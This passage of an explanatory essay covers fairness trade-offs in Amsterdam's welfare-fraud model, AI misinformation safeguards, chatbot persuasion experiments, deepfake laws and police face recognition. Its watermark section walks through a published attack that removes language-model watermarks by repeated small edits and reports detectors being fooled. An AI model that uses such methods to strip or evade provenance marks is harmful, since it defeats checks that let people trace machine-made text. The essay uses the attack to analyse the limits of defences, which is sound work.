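If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, only the first term can differ between them, and it depends entirely on the base rate. Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.8, and the base rate is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications that deserve investigation | 500 | 200 |
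| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |
| Share of group flagged | 50% | 20% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the software catches the same share of bad applications in each. But an honest member of group A is four times as likely to be investigated as an honest member of group B. The software also flags a much larger share of group A than of group B, so it is far from statistical parity.

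The office could lower group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent and keep its flags just as reliable, but only by lowering the group's true positive rate to 20 per cent. It would then miss 400 of the 500 bad applications in group A while still catching most of those in group B. To flag equal shares of both groups, it would have to miss more bad applications in group A, investigate more honest people in group B, or do both.

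No scientific breakthrough can remove this limit, because it follows from algebra. Better prediction would reduce its effect, because as PPV approaches 1, the false positive rates of both groups fall towards zero, and so does the gap between them. But software that predicts what people will do, or judges whether they are honest, is unlikely to become perfect. As long as it makes mistakes and base rates differ, somebody has to decide which inequality is more acceptable. A city council can make that decision today, since more research on the formula would not settle it.

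The base rates may also be inaccurate, because the formula relies on which applications were recorded as bad. If caseworkers have been quicker to find fault with group A, their judgement accounts for part of the difference between 50 and 20 per cent, and the conflict may be smaller than it looks. The office would then need better records to tell how hard a choice it faced.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

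Dutch officials had reason to be careful with welfare software because an algorithm had played a leading part in a childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and the government resigned. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find more real problems among those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It spent hundreds of thousands of euros on the project over about five years, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. It hired consultants, spoke to academics, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

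Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for the code and documents in January 2023, and the city handed them over at once. Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from the newsroom's technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Smart Check used 15 features of an application to predict whether it deserved investigation. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists information on housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. No feature stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some might act as stand-ins for them. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff can see what raised a score. The system flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One employee checked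 the flag, a second carried out any investigation, and a third made the final decision. An investigation could still be unpleasant for an honest applicant, since investigators could demand bank statements and visit homes.

The developers trained the model on past investigations and tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained for this original model show how much the verdict depends on the measure:

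| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the false discovery rate. The base rate, calculated from these numbers, was about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch ones, so the conditions for the conflict were present.

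The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in a group who are wrongly flagged. It did so because needless investigations do harm, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on efficiency. Equalising the false positive share is defensible, but it does not protect honest people in each group equally. If the office in the earlier example wrongly flagged 5 per cent of each group, that would be 50 of the 500 honest people in group A (10 per cent) and 50 of the 800 in group B (about 6 per cent).

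In the first test, the model was biased by the city's chosen measure. It was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The caseworkers whose screening it was meant to replace had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

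The city then reweighted the training data, which changes how much each past case counts when the model learns. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The model therefore learned a weaker link between suspicion and traits correlated with a non-Western nationality. In testing, the false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal. The city did not try to correct any other bias.

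From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, with real consequences. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and found problems at about the same rate as caseworkers had. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot, though *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the whole project in autumn 2024. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still describes the model as treating almost all groups more equally than the existing process.

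### A trade-off the theorem does not require

Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. Lighthouse Reports treats both results as unavoidable and writes that when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

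The formula rules out perfect equality on all the measures at once, but two groups can still move closer together on every measure. Suppose the welfare office in the earlier example had begun with outdated records for group A, so that it wrongly flagged 250 of the group's members instead of 100. Group A's false positive rate would have been 50 per cent, against 5 per cent in group B. Its false discovery rate would have been 38 per cent, against 20, and the office would have flagged 65 per cent of the group, against 20. Correcting the records would then have produced the figures in the table, narrowing all three gaps without any change in the base rates.

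The office in this example gained by making fewer mistakes. Reweighting gives a model no new information about applicants, so it tends to shift mistakes between groups, which can easily improve one measure and worsen another. But the formula doesn't imply that treating immigrants more fairly must make things worse for parents. A city that had tested the effects on both groups from the start might have found a model that was better for both, or learned that it couldn't.

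### Why the pilot failed

The threshold is the best explanation for the excess of investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation according to the city's labels, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. A threshold that suits the training data can therefore be much too low in actual use. For example, suppose a model catches 60 per cent of bad applications and wrongly flags 30 per cent of good ones. Two-thirds of its flags would be correct if half of all applications were bad, but only about 13 per cent would be correct if 7 per cent were bad. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this problem by raising the threshold.

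A low threshold does not readily explain why the bias changed direction. The city may have corrected too much. It chose the weights to cancel a disparity in older applications, and if that disparity was smaller among the people who applied in 2023, the same weights would have biased the model in the opposite direction. Chance may also have played a part, since a three-month pilot produces fairly few mistakes to compare by sex and nationality. Both explanations are guesses without the individual records, which European data protection law prevented the city from sharing. The city instead ran Lighthouse's tests itself and returned totals, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

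The labels may be the most serious problem. The city admitted that staff had to use their own judgement to decide what deserved investigation, so the model learned their habits along with any real signs of error. The bias tests had the same weakness because city staff decided which flags were wrong. If the staff became stricter or more lenient between the first test and the pilot, the measured bias could have changed even if the model's behaviour had not. Obermeyer and colleagues could check their hospital's scores against blood tests and diagnoses, but Amsterdam had no such independent measure, and reweighting can't supply one.

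These problems call for clearer labels, more representative data and a better threshold, and a city could work on all three without new science. A second attempt might still have failed, and Amsterdam did not make one. Ordinary statistical tests did detect the failure within months, and the city acted on the results. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

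### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Suppose a lender tests two models on the same applicants, drawn equally from two groups, and each model wrongly rejects 100 reliable borrowers. The first wrongly rejects 80 from one group and 20 from the other, while the second wrongly rejects 50 from each. If both models are also equally good at spotting people who will not repay, the lender loses nothing by choosing the second. American lawyers call a model like the second a less discriminatory alternative.

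The idea is older than machine learning. The *Playbook* recounts a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for new staff. The prison system wanted strong guards, but its rule excluded many women, and it could have tested applicants' strength directly.

To look for an alternative, a developer trains many candidate models with different inputs, targets and settings, and discards those that do the job noticeably worse. The developer then compares the remaining models' errors across groups, using cases that none of the models saw in training. This takes computing time but no new theory. In a small example, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models with different targets. The models were about equally good at finding patients in need, but one put nearly twice as large a share of Black patients in the highest-risk group as another.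 *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that can help pick the least biased of those three targets from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data. A developer can also search over inputs, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies how the choice of risk factors affects the same hospital case.

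Searching for a fairer model can fail if the target is wrong, because the most accurate models may then be the most biased. This could have happened in a contest to predict medical costs. A developer who tries hundreds of models may also pick one that looks fair in the test data only by luck. Amsterdam's reweighted model, too, looked fair in testing. It therefore makes sense to hold back recent cases for a final check, compare several groups at once, and repeat the comparison once the model is in use.

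A developer also has to check that the model works at all, because choosing the least discriminatory version of a hiring tool that doesn't work would do applicants little good. Software that scored job applicants at random would pass most bias audits, because it would be equally inaccurate for every group. Narayanan knows of no seller of automated hiring tools that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. He cites journalists who found that one video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

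### Deciding without a prediction

Two years after replying to the *Statement on AI Risk* with Lazar and Howard, Narayanan judged that the movement for fair algorithms had been "only minimally effective at preventing harms" from automated decisions. He found few cases in which treating the problem as discrimination had led to an adequate remedy. One was Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased CV-screening tool.

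This is a setback for anyone who expected fairness statistics to be the main way to reduce bias. Narayanan thinks the deeper trouble often lies in the institution that uses the model, the lack of any way to appeal, or a political disagreement that no definition of fairness can settle. He does not blame a missing discovery, so this is less of a setback for the 2023 argument. He recommends studying how organisations make decisions and what happens to people afterwards.

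Sometimes it is better to do without the model. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Narayanan argue for this in *Against Predictive Optimization*. Predictive optimization means using machine learning to predict how individuals will turn out and basing decisions about them on those predictions. Narayanan discusses one of the paper's objections, that such a system needs precise goals at the outset, while officials usually discover what they value by comparing actual policies. The alternative is often to decide by published categories. The United States did this with scarce vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Wang and colleagues think the policy balanced different values notably well.

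An agency can also spend its money on helping more people instead of choosing among them more accurately. For example, a city might have a budget for 1,000 places on a support programme, and a model to pick the neediest applicants might cost as much as 100 of them. The city could use the model to fill 900 places or use a simple rule to fill all 1,000. Which option helps more depends on how much better the model would choose. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that widening access does more good than improving the predictions under certain conditions.

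In other cases the decision is so harmful that no available prediction is good enough to justify it. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that even a short detention before trial is a grave harm, which only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify. They found that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Other researchers may weigh liberty and safety differently, but if Stevenson and Mayson are right, a tool with equal error rates would be no more acceptable than COMPAS.

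Abandoning a model does not by itself make decisions fair. A hospital that drops its risk scores still has to choose who gets its limited places, and Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that humans are biased too. When Amsterdam shelved Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers, who had their own record of wrongly investigating women. The city could not tell which was fairer, because the model had entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was nothing to compare it with. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers would have allowed a comparison, and medical researchers have tested treatments this way for decades.

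## Can AI-made misinformation be limited with existing methods?

Existing methods are harder to apply to generated content than to biased scores. An auditor can compare a welfare model's flags with what investigators later found, but nobody keeps such a record for a generated photograph of a riot that never happened, and the person who made it does not want to be audited. The same software also produces harmless pictures, so switching it off would be a serious loss to its other users. Some kinds of misuse, however, are much easier to limit than others.

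AI misinformation usually means one of four problems, and they need different remedies:

- Someone makes false content on purpose, such as a picture of an imaginary bombing. The harm depends on people seeing and believing it, so it helps to expose the fake or slow its spread.
- Someone impersonates a real person or organisation, for instance by cloning a voice to ask a relative for money. One victim is enough, and a correction the next day comes too late. A relative who calls back on a known number is better protected.
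- Someone makes a sexual image of a real person without consent. This does harm even if every viewer knows the image is fake, so a label does little good.
- A chatbot talks someone round in a conversation adapted to that person. Everything it tells them may be true, which leaves a fact-checker nothing to correct.

Chatbots that invent facts by accident, as with the cargo of the Chinese ship, raise a separate question of reliability.

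### Signed records of origin

Making genuine files easier to recognise can help expose fakes. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, runs a standard called Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or AI generator attaches a record to the file and signs it cryptographically, so anyone can check whether either has since been altered. According to a Washington Post article copied in the AI Incident Database, the record can name the camera model, editing software or AI system. The group's members include Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok.

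A valid signature shows where a file came from, but not whether its caption is true. A real photograph of an old flood would pass the check even if someone presented it as today's news. A missing record proves little, because many genuine pictures never had one and taking a screenshot removes it. Forgers can also leave Content Credentials off their files, so the credentials are most useful to people who want others to believe them, such as news agencies.

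Labelling of AI-made content often fails even when the AI company cooperates. In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms, and only YouTube disclosed its origin, in a notice that was hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

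These results probably overstate how well labelling works, since the test used only tools from large companies that say they support it. But much of the failure has a simple technical cause. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, explains that Meta's generator writes its notice into a metadata field that Instagram reads but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google use C2PA records instead. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow". He seems to be right that no new research is needed. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit five months earlier.

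### A watermark in 200 tokens

A watermark puts the signal into the content itself, so it can survive when somebody copies a text into another document. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each new token, the software uses the preceding ones to pick a random part of the vocabulary as "green", then makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. Readers notice nothing unusual, but a detector that has the rule can identify and count the green tokens.

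To judge whether the count is suspiciously high, the detector calculates a z-score, for which *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formula:

z = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*)

*T* is the number of tokens, *G* is how many of them are green, and *γ* is the green share of the vocabulary. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is 30/7.1, or 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

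If someone replaces half of the text with a passage that has no watermark, the 100 remaining original tokens still contain about 65 green ones, and the 100 new tokens contain about 50 by chance. The expected green count falls to 115 and z to 2.1. About one unmarked text in 60 scores at least that high, so a university that accused every student whose work reached that score would accuse many innocent students.

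Scattered changes do more damage than a single new passage. As *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains, a changed token also upsets the scoring of its neighbours, because the detector uses it to work out which of the next tokens were green. If the rule looks back one token and an editor replaces a random half of the text, only about 50 of the 200 tokens will still have their original predecessor and be original themselves. The signal then almost disappears, but a longer text can make up for some of the loss:

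| Text | Expected green tokens | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 130 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 200 tokens, half replaced in one block | 115 | 100 | 2.1 |
| 200 tokens, half replaced at random | 107.5 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 800 tokens, half replaced in one block | 460 | 400 | 4.2 |

A developer can also strengthen the watermark by letting the model compare several possible continuations and favour those with more green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used this method to reach an average z-score above 5 with as few as 35 tokens. A short social media post could therefore carry a detectable watermark, as long as nobody edited it much.

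### Why a determined forger can remove it

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a watermark as strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can judge whether an altered response answers the prompt as well as the original, and can also make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality. Over many steps, these changes must be able to lead to a wide range of other good responses.

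The attack follows from these assumptions. The attacker changes a few words, keeps the change if the text is still good enough, undoes it if not, and repeats. If a watermark detector rarely flags human writing by mistake, only a small share of all good responses can carry the watermark, so after enough steps the text will almost certainly have lost it. The text may no longer mean quite the same as the original, but this doesn't matter to a student who wants an essay that gets the same grade.

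Zhang and colleagues tried this on news text from Meta's Llama 2 with three watermarks. The average z-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 then compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1, a strong preference for the original, to +1. The averages were between −0.09 and −0.07, so the loss of quality was small, though these scores cover only the texts on which the attack worked. The attackers needed neither the secret key nor a model as good as the one that wrote the text.

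Assurance is therefore impossible while the two assumptions hold, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to become easier to satisfy as models improve. A weak watermark, which resists only certain kinds of editing, can still make misinformation more expensive or less convenient to produce, and it will catch people who copy and paste. But forgers can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it without a watermark.

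### Detectors without a watermark

Detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, so they don't need the forger's help. Zhang and colleagues already criticized them on several grounds in 2023. Liang and colleagues had found that several detectors were biased against non-native English speakers, and OpenAI told teachers that AI detectors did not work.

More recent results are mixed at best. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from 13 AI companies, found six, and fooled all but one. Two months earlier it had found that Pangram, a detector for AI-written text, often misclassified a chatbot's output when it rhymed. Both tests involved someone trying to deceive the software, so they are a better guide to what a forger could do than to the error rate on ordinary posts.

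When fakes are rare, even a good detector can flag more genuine pictures than fake ones, for the same reason that Amsterdam's welfare model flagged too many people. If 1 per cent of pictures are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine ones, more than two-thirds of the pictures it flags will be genuine. A newsroom can use such a tool to decide which pictures to examine first, but a platform that deleted everything the tool flagged would remove mostly genuine pictures.

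### Labels, notes and warnings

If a platform recognises an AI-generated post and labels it, the label tells readers where the post came from, although they may care more about whether it is true. So far, labels don't seem to make readers harder to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect on people's views. Labels could still change what people share or whom they trust, which that result doesn't cover. According to Indicator, ordinary users struggle to interpret AI labels, and people sometimes dismiss true images as synthetic. Incomplete labelling could also lead readers to misplace their trust, if they assume that anything without a label is real.

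Crowd-written notes address whether a post is true. On X, volunteers write corrections and rate one another's, and the platform shows a note once people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to control the notes, but agreement takes time, so notes come too late to help most victims of impersonation. The delay may matter more than how persuasive the note is. Suppose a note halves a post's subsequent views. It would reduce total views by 40 per cent if it appeared after 20 per cent of the views the post would otherwise get, but by only 10 per cent if it appeared after 80 per cent. Notes that appear quickly might therefore reduce sharing a lot, even if they do little to change what early readers believe.

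Warnings given before exposure avoid the delay. They teach people a common trick, such as putting a new caption on an old photograph, so that they recognise it later. But warnings may also make people suspicious of everything. Suppose 40 per cent of people believe a false headline and 70 per cent believe a true one, and a warning lowers these figures to 30 and 60. People are no better at telling the two apart, and they trust accurate news less. Researchers who measured only belief in false headlines would wrongly conclude that the warning had succeeded.

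People could get better at noticing false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their conversation partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

### Can anything limit persuasion by true claims?

Those experiments, first published in June 2026, are the strongest evidence so far that AI can out-argue skilled people in writing. They consisted of four studies, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, which chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

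| Human persuaders | Change in participants' views, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation before the first study, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Before the second study, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. This coaching narrowed the gap with the AI, but the change in the debaters' own performance was small enough to be due to chance.

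The AI's advantage appears to come from saying more. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. But the restrictions changed the length and speed of the AI's messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims.

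Personalisation may matter less than many people fear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. A campaign might therefore not need to know much about a voter, and could do well by answering every objection with more facts.

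The last study tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence on average and the AI by 21.3 pence.

None of the usual tools works well against this kind of influence when the claims are true. A provenance record or watermark could show that a machine wrote the message, but if the labelling result holds, readers would still be persuaded. Fact-checkers would have no false claim to correct. The EU AI Act bans AI that uses purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, but that ban would be hard to apply to an accurate, one-sided argument about tax policy.

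Chat services could already limit the length and speed of their AI's messages on political subjects, since slowing the AI down in the experiment removed its advantage over the best human group. This would probably annoy people who want a full answer, and a hostile campaign running its own model would ignore the limit. Platforms can also require account holders to prove that they are a person or a known organisation, which Hackenburg and colleagues mention as a barrier to AI persuasion. This limits who can start a conversation, regardless of what they argue.

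It is harder to say whether society should stop true claims from persuading people. Charities, lawyers and parliamentary candidates choose facts that help their case, and nobody calls all of it manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI could help small groups compete with rich ones and leave people better informed. They also worry that companies could skew public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for. If the problem is power over public debate, requiring claims to be true would not solve it, and disclosing who is paying for the argument might be more useful.

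### Is the supply of fakes really the problem?

Some researchers think AI-made content will change public opinion less than its quality suggests. Even before chatbots, people could find more falsehoods than they had time to read. On this view, misinformation is limited by how many people want it and how many platforms show it to them, so making it cheaper or better would have little effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this, despite their own results. They note that online content varies much more in how many people see it than in how strongly it persuades each of them. Suppose one conversation moves each of 1,000 people by 12.9 points, and a crude post moves each of a million people by 0.1. The post has almost eight times the total effect. The people in the experiments were also paid to take part, and getting an unpaid voter to argue with a stranger's chatbot for 14 minutes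 is much harder. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, who found small effects from political advertising across 59 randomised experiments.

The latest evidence comes from September 2026, when the researchers contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations. The effect of a single conversation before an election campaign would probably fade by polling day.

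But 1.9 points would matter in a close election if the conversations reached enough people, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so the company behind a popular chatbot already has wide distribution. The view that demand and distribution matter most is therefore more convincing for anonymous fakes than for persuasion by a chatbot people already use.

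Regulators can act on the distribution of AI-made misinformation without new science. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, asked for comments on its rule against impersonating governments and businesses. According to Newsroom America, the FTC was considering whether to act against ways of optimising online advertisements that may help impersonation scams. A platform that stops running a fraudster's advertisement protects potential victims even if no one can detect the cloned voice in it.

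Sexual deepfakes are a different problem because they can do enormous harm without reaching a large audience. A single image sent to one school can be enough, and it harms the victim even if nobody believes it is real.

### Laws on marking and sexual deepfakes

The American Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly share, or threaten to share, intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The law has been in full effect since 19 May 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The next day, news outlets reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited victims to report any platform that missed the deadline.

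Platforms already know how to take images down, and they don't need a detector if the victim identifies the picture. But the victim has to find it first, and the Legal 500 article notes that this is hard without uploading a photograph of oneself to a third-party search service. Removal within 48 hours can still be too late if classmates have already saved copies.

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The requirement should fix one of the gaps that Indicator found, where a generator adds no usable mark. It can't ensure that a platform reads the mark and shows it to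 anyone, and a forger with an open-weight model may ignore the requirement.

A separate ban that took effect on the same day covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the ban applies to providers if such images are the system's purpose or a reasonably foreseeable outcome that users can reproduce. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, providers can keep such a system on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards. People who use a system to make the images also break the law.

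The ban gives authorities a reason to act before anyone publishes an image, but its first day was not encouraging. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports an investigation by Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz for Indicator, which found that nine of the ten most popular "nudifier" sites, which remove the clothes from people in photographs, were still available in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most seemed to rely on users confirming that they had consent.

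These sites depend on other businesses, which may be easier to regulate. The think tank Agora, as reported in Krone's *KI-Deepfakes*, found that all ten used the internet company Cloudflare and eight let people sign in with a Google account. At least five took payment through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. The European Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. These companies could drop a known nudifier without a new detection method, though its owner could return under another name. Enforcement will also be uneven at first, since Austria, for example, has no authority to supervise the ban.

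Some people who dislike a tool still oppose banning it. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt that people should shun such apps, but that Minnesota's law was so broad that it was almost certainly unconstitutional. The European version is narrower because it depends on consent, purpose and safeguards, but those conditions make it harder for an inspector to prove a breach.

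Mantzarlis and Shultz ran into this difficulty in their tests. To avoid undressing a real person without consent, they uploaded a realistic picture of someone who does not exist. No site rejected it because of its content, eight began to process it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Since the ban protects identifiable people, these results don't prove that the sites would have accepted a photograph of a real woman who had not consented. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either to see how the sites process pictures or to let approved testers use real photographs donated by volunteers.

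## Can AI surveillance be limited with existing methods?

Surveillance can do harm by working as intended, so more accurate software can do more harm. If a government films a demonstration of 10,000 people, software that recognises 95 per cent of them gives it 9,500 names, while software that recognises 60 per cent gives it 6,000. A legislature can already forbid the filming or the compiling of names, but it is hard to get governments and companies to accept such limits and keep to them.

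Some opponents of police face recognition therefore do not base their case on its errors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers the technology too dangerous whether or not it is accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

### A million faces

With live face recognition, a camera films passers-by while software compares each face with a watchlist and alerts an officer if two faces are similar enough. Suppose the police scan 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are on the watchlist. The software detects 90 per cent of those 100 and gives a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 8 per cent of its alarms are right. With a tenth as many false alarms, 47 per cent would be right.

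| False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | People scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0009% | 90 | 9 | 91% | 1,000,000 |

The lowest rate in the table comes from a real trial in Western Australia. Police there reported more than 905,000 scans and 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. About 96 per cent of the alerts were correct. Police in Greater Manchester report one misidentification in more than a million scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*.

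These are the forces' own figures, and they don't include the number of wanted people the cameras missed. A low average error rate can also hide a high rate for one ethnic group. Essex Police paused its use of the cameras in March 2026 over worries about accuracy and bias, then revised its procedures and said it was confident it could resume. Still, the complaint that most alarms are false seems weak when applied to the best current systems. Wrongful stops have become rarer, although the police still scan everyone who passes the cameras.

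### What the police gain

Police argue that the cameras find people officers would otherwise miss. London's Metropolitan Police credits its deployments with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. At a Manchester carnival in August 2026, 34 alerts led to 11 arrests, and the cameras identified a missing child. Officers used other alerts to check whether registered sex offenders were keeping to their conditions. Within seconds, the system deletes the data of people who don't match, so on this view an innocent passer-by loses very little.

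Arrest totals are weak evidence of benefit, though, because they don't show how many of those arrested the police would have caught anyway. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that Suffolk police made four arrests across three operations, but two of them came during a deployment in which the cameras raised no alerts. Hampshire's force scanned 406,001 faces over a year and recorded 26 arrests, or about one for every 15,600 scans. The campaign group Big Brother Watch calls this "completely disproportionate".

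Whether it is disproportionate depends partly on how much harm a scan does. Immediate deletion prevents the police from building a record of everyone's movements, but only while the force keeps that setting on. The force could also load a watchlist of protesters into the same van's system next year. The group's director and a man whom the system had confused with his brother challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy, but the High Court dismissed the case in April 2026, finding that the revised policy put sufficient legal limits on the cameras.

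### When a match becomes an arrest

Detectives also use face recognition after a crime to identify a stranger in a photograph. This is riskier because the suspect may not be in the database. Suppose the database holds 10 million faces and the software confuses two strangers once in every million comparisons. A search will produce about 10 lookalikes, even if the culprit isn't among them.

In 2021 police in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee Williams on a Maryland warrant after such a search wrongly linked her to bank fraud. She spent six months in jail, though her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland. In April 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said she was the fourteenth person in the United States publicly known to have been wrongly arrested after a false match. The true number may be higher, because a case can be counted only if the person arrested learns that software was involved.

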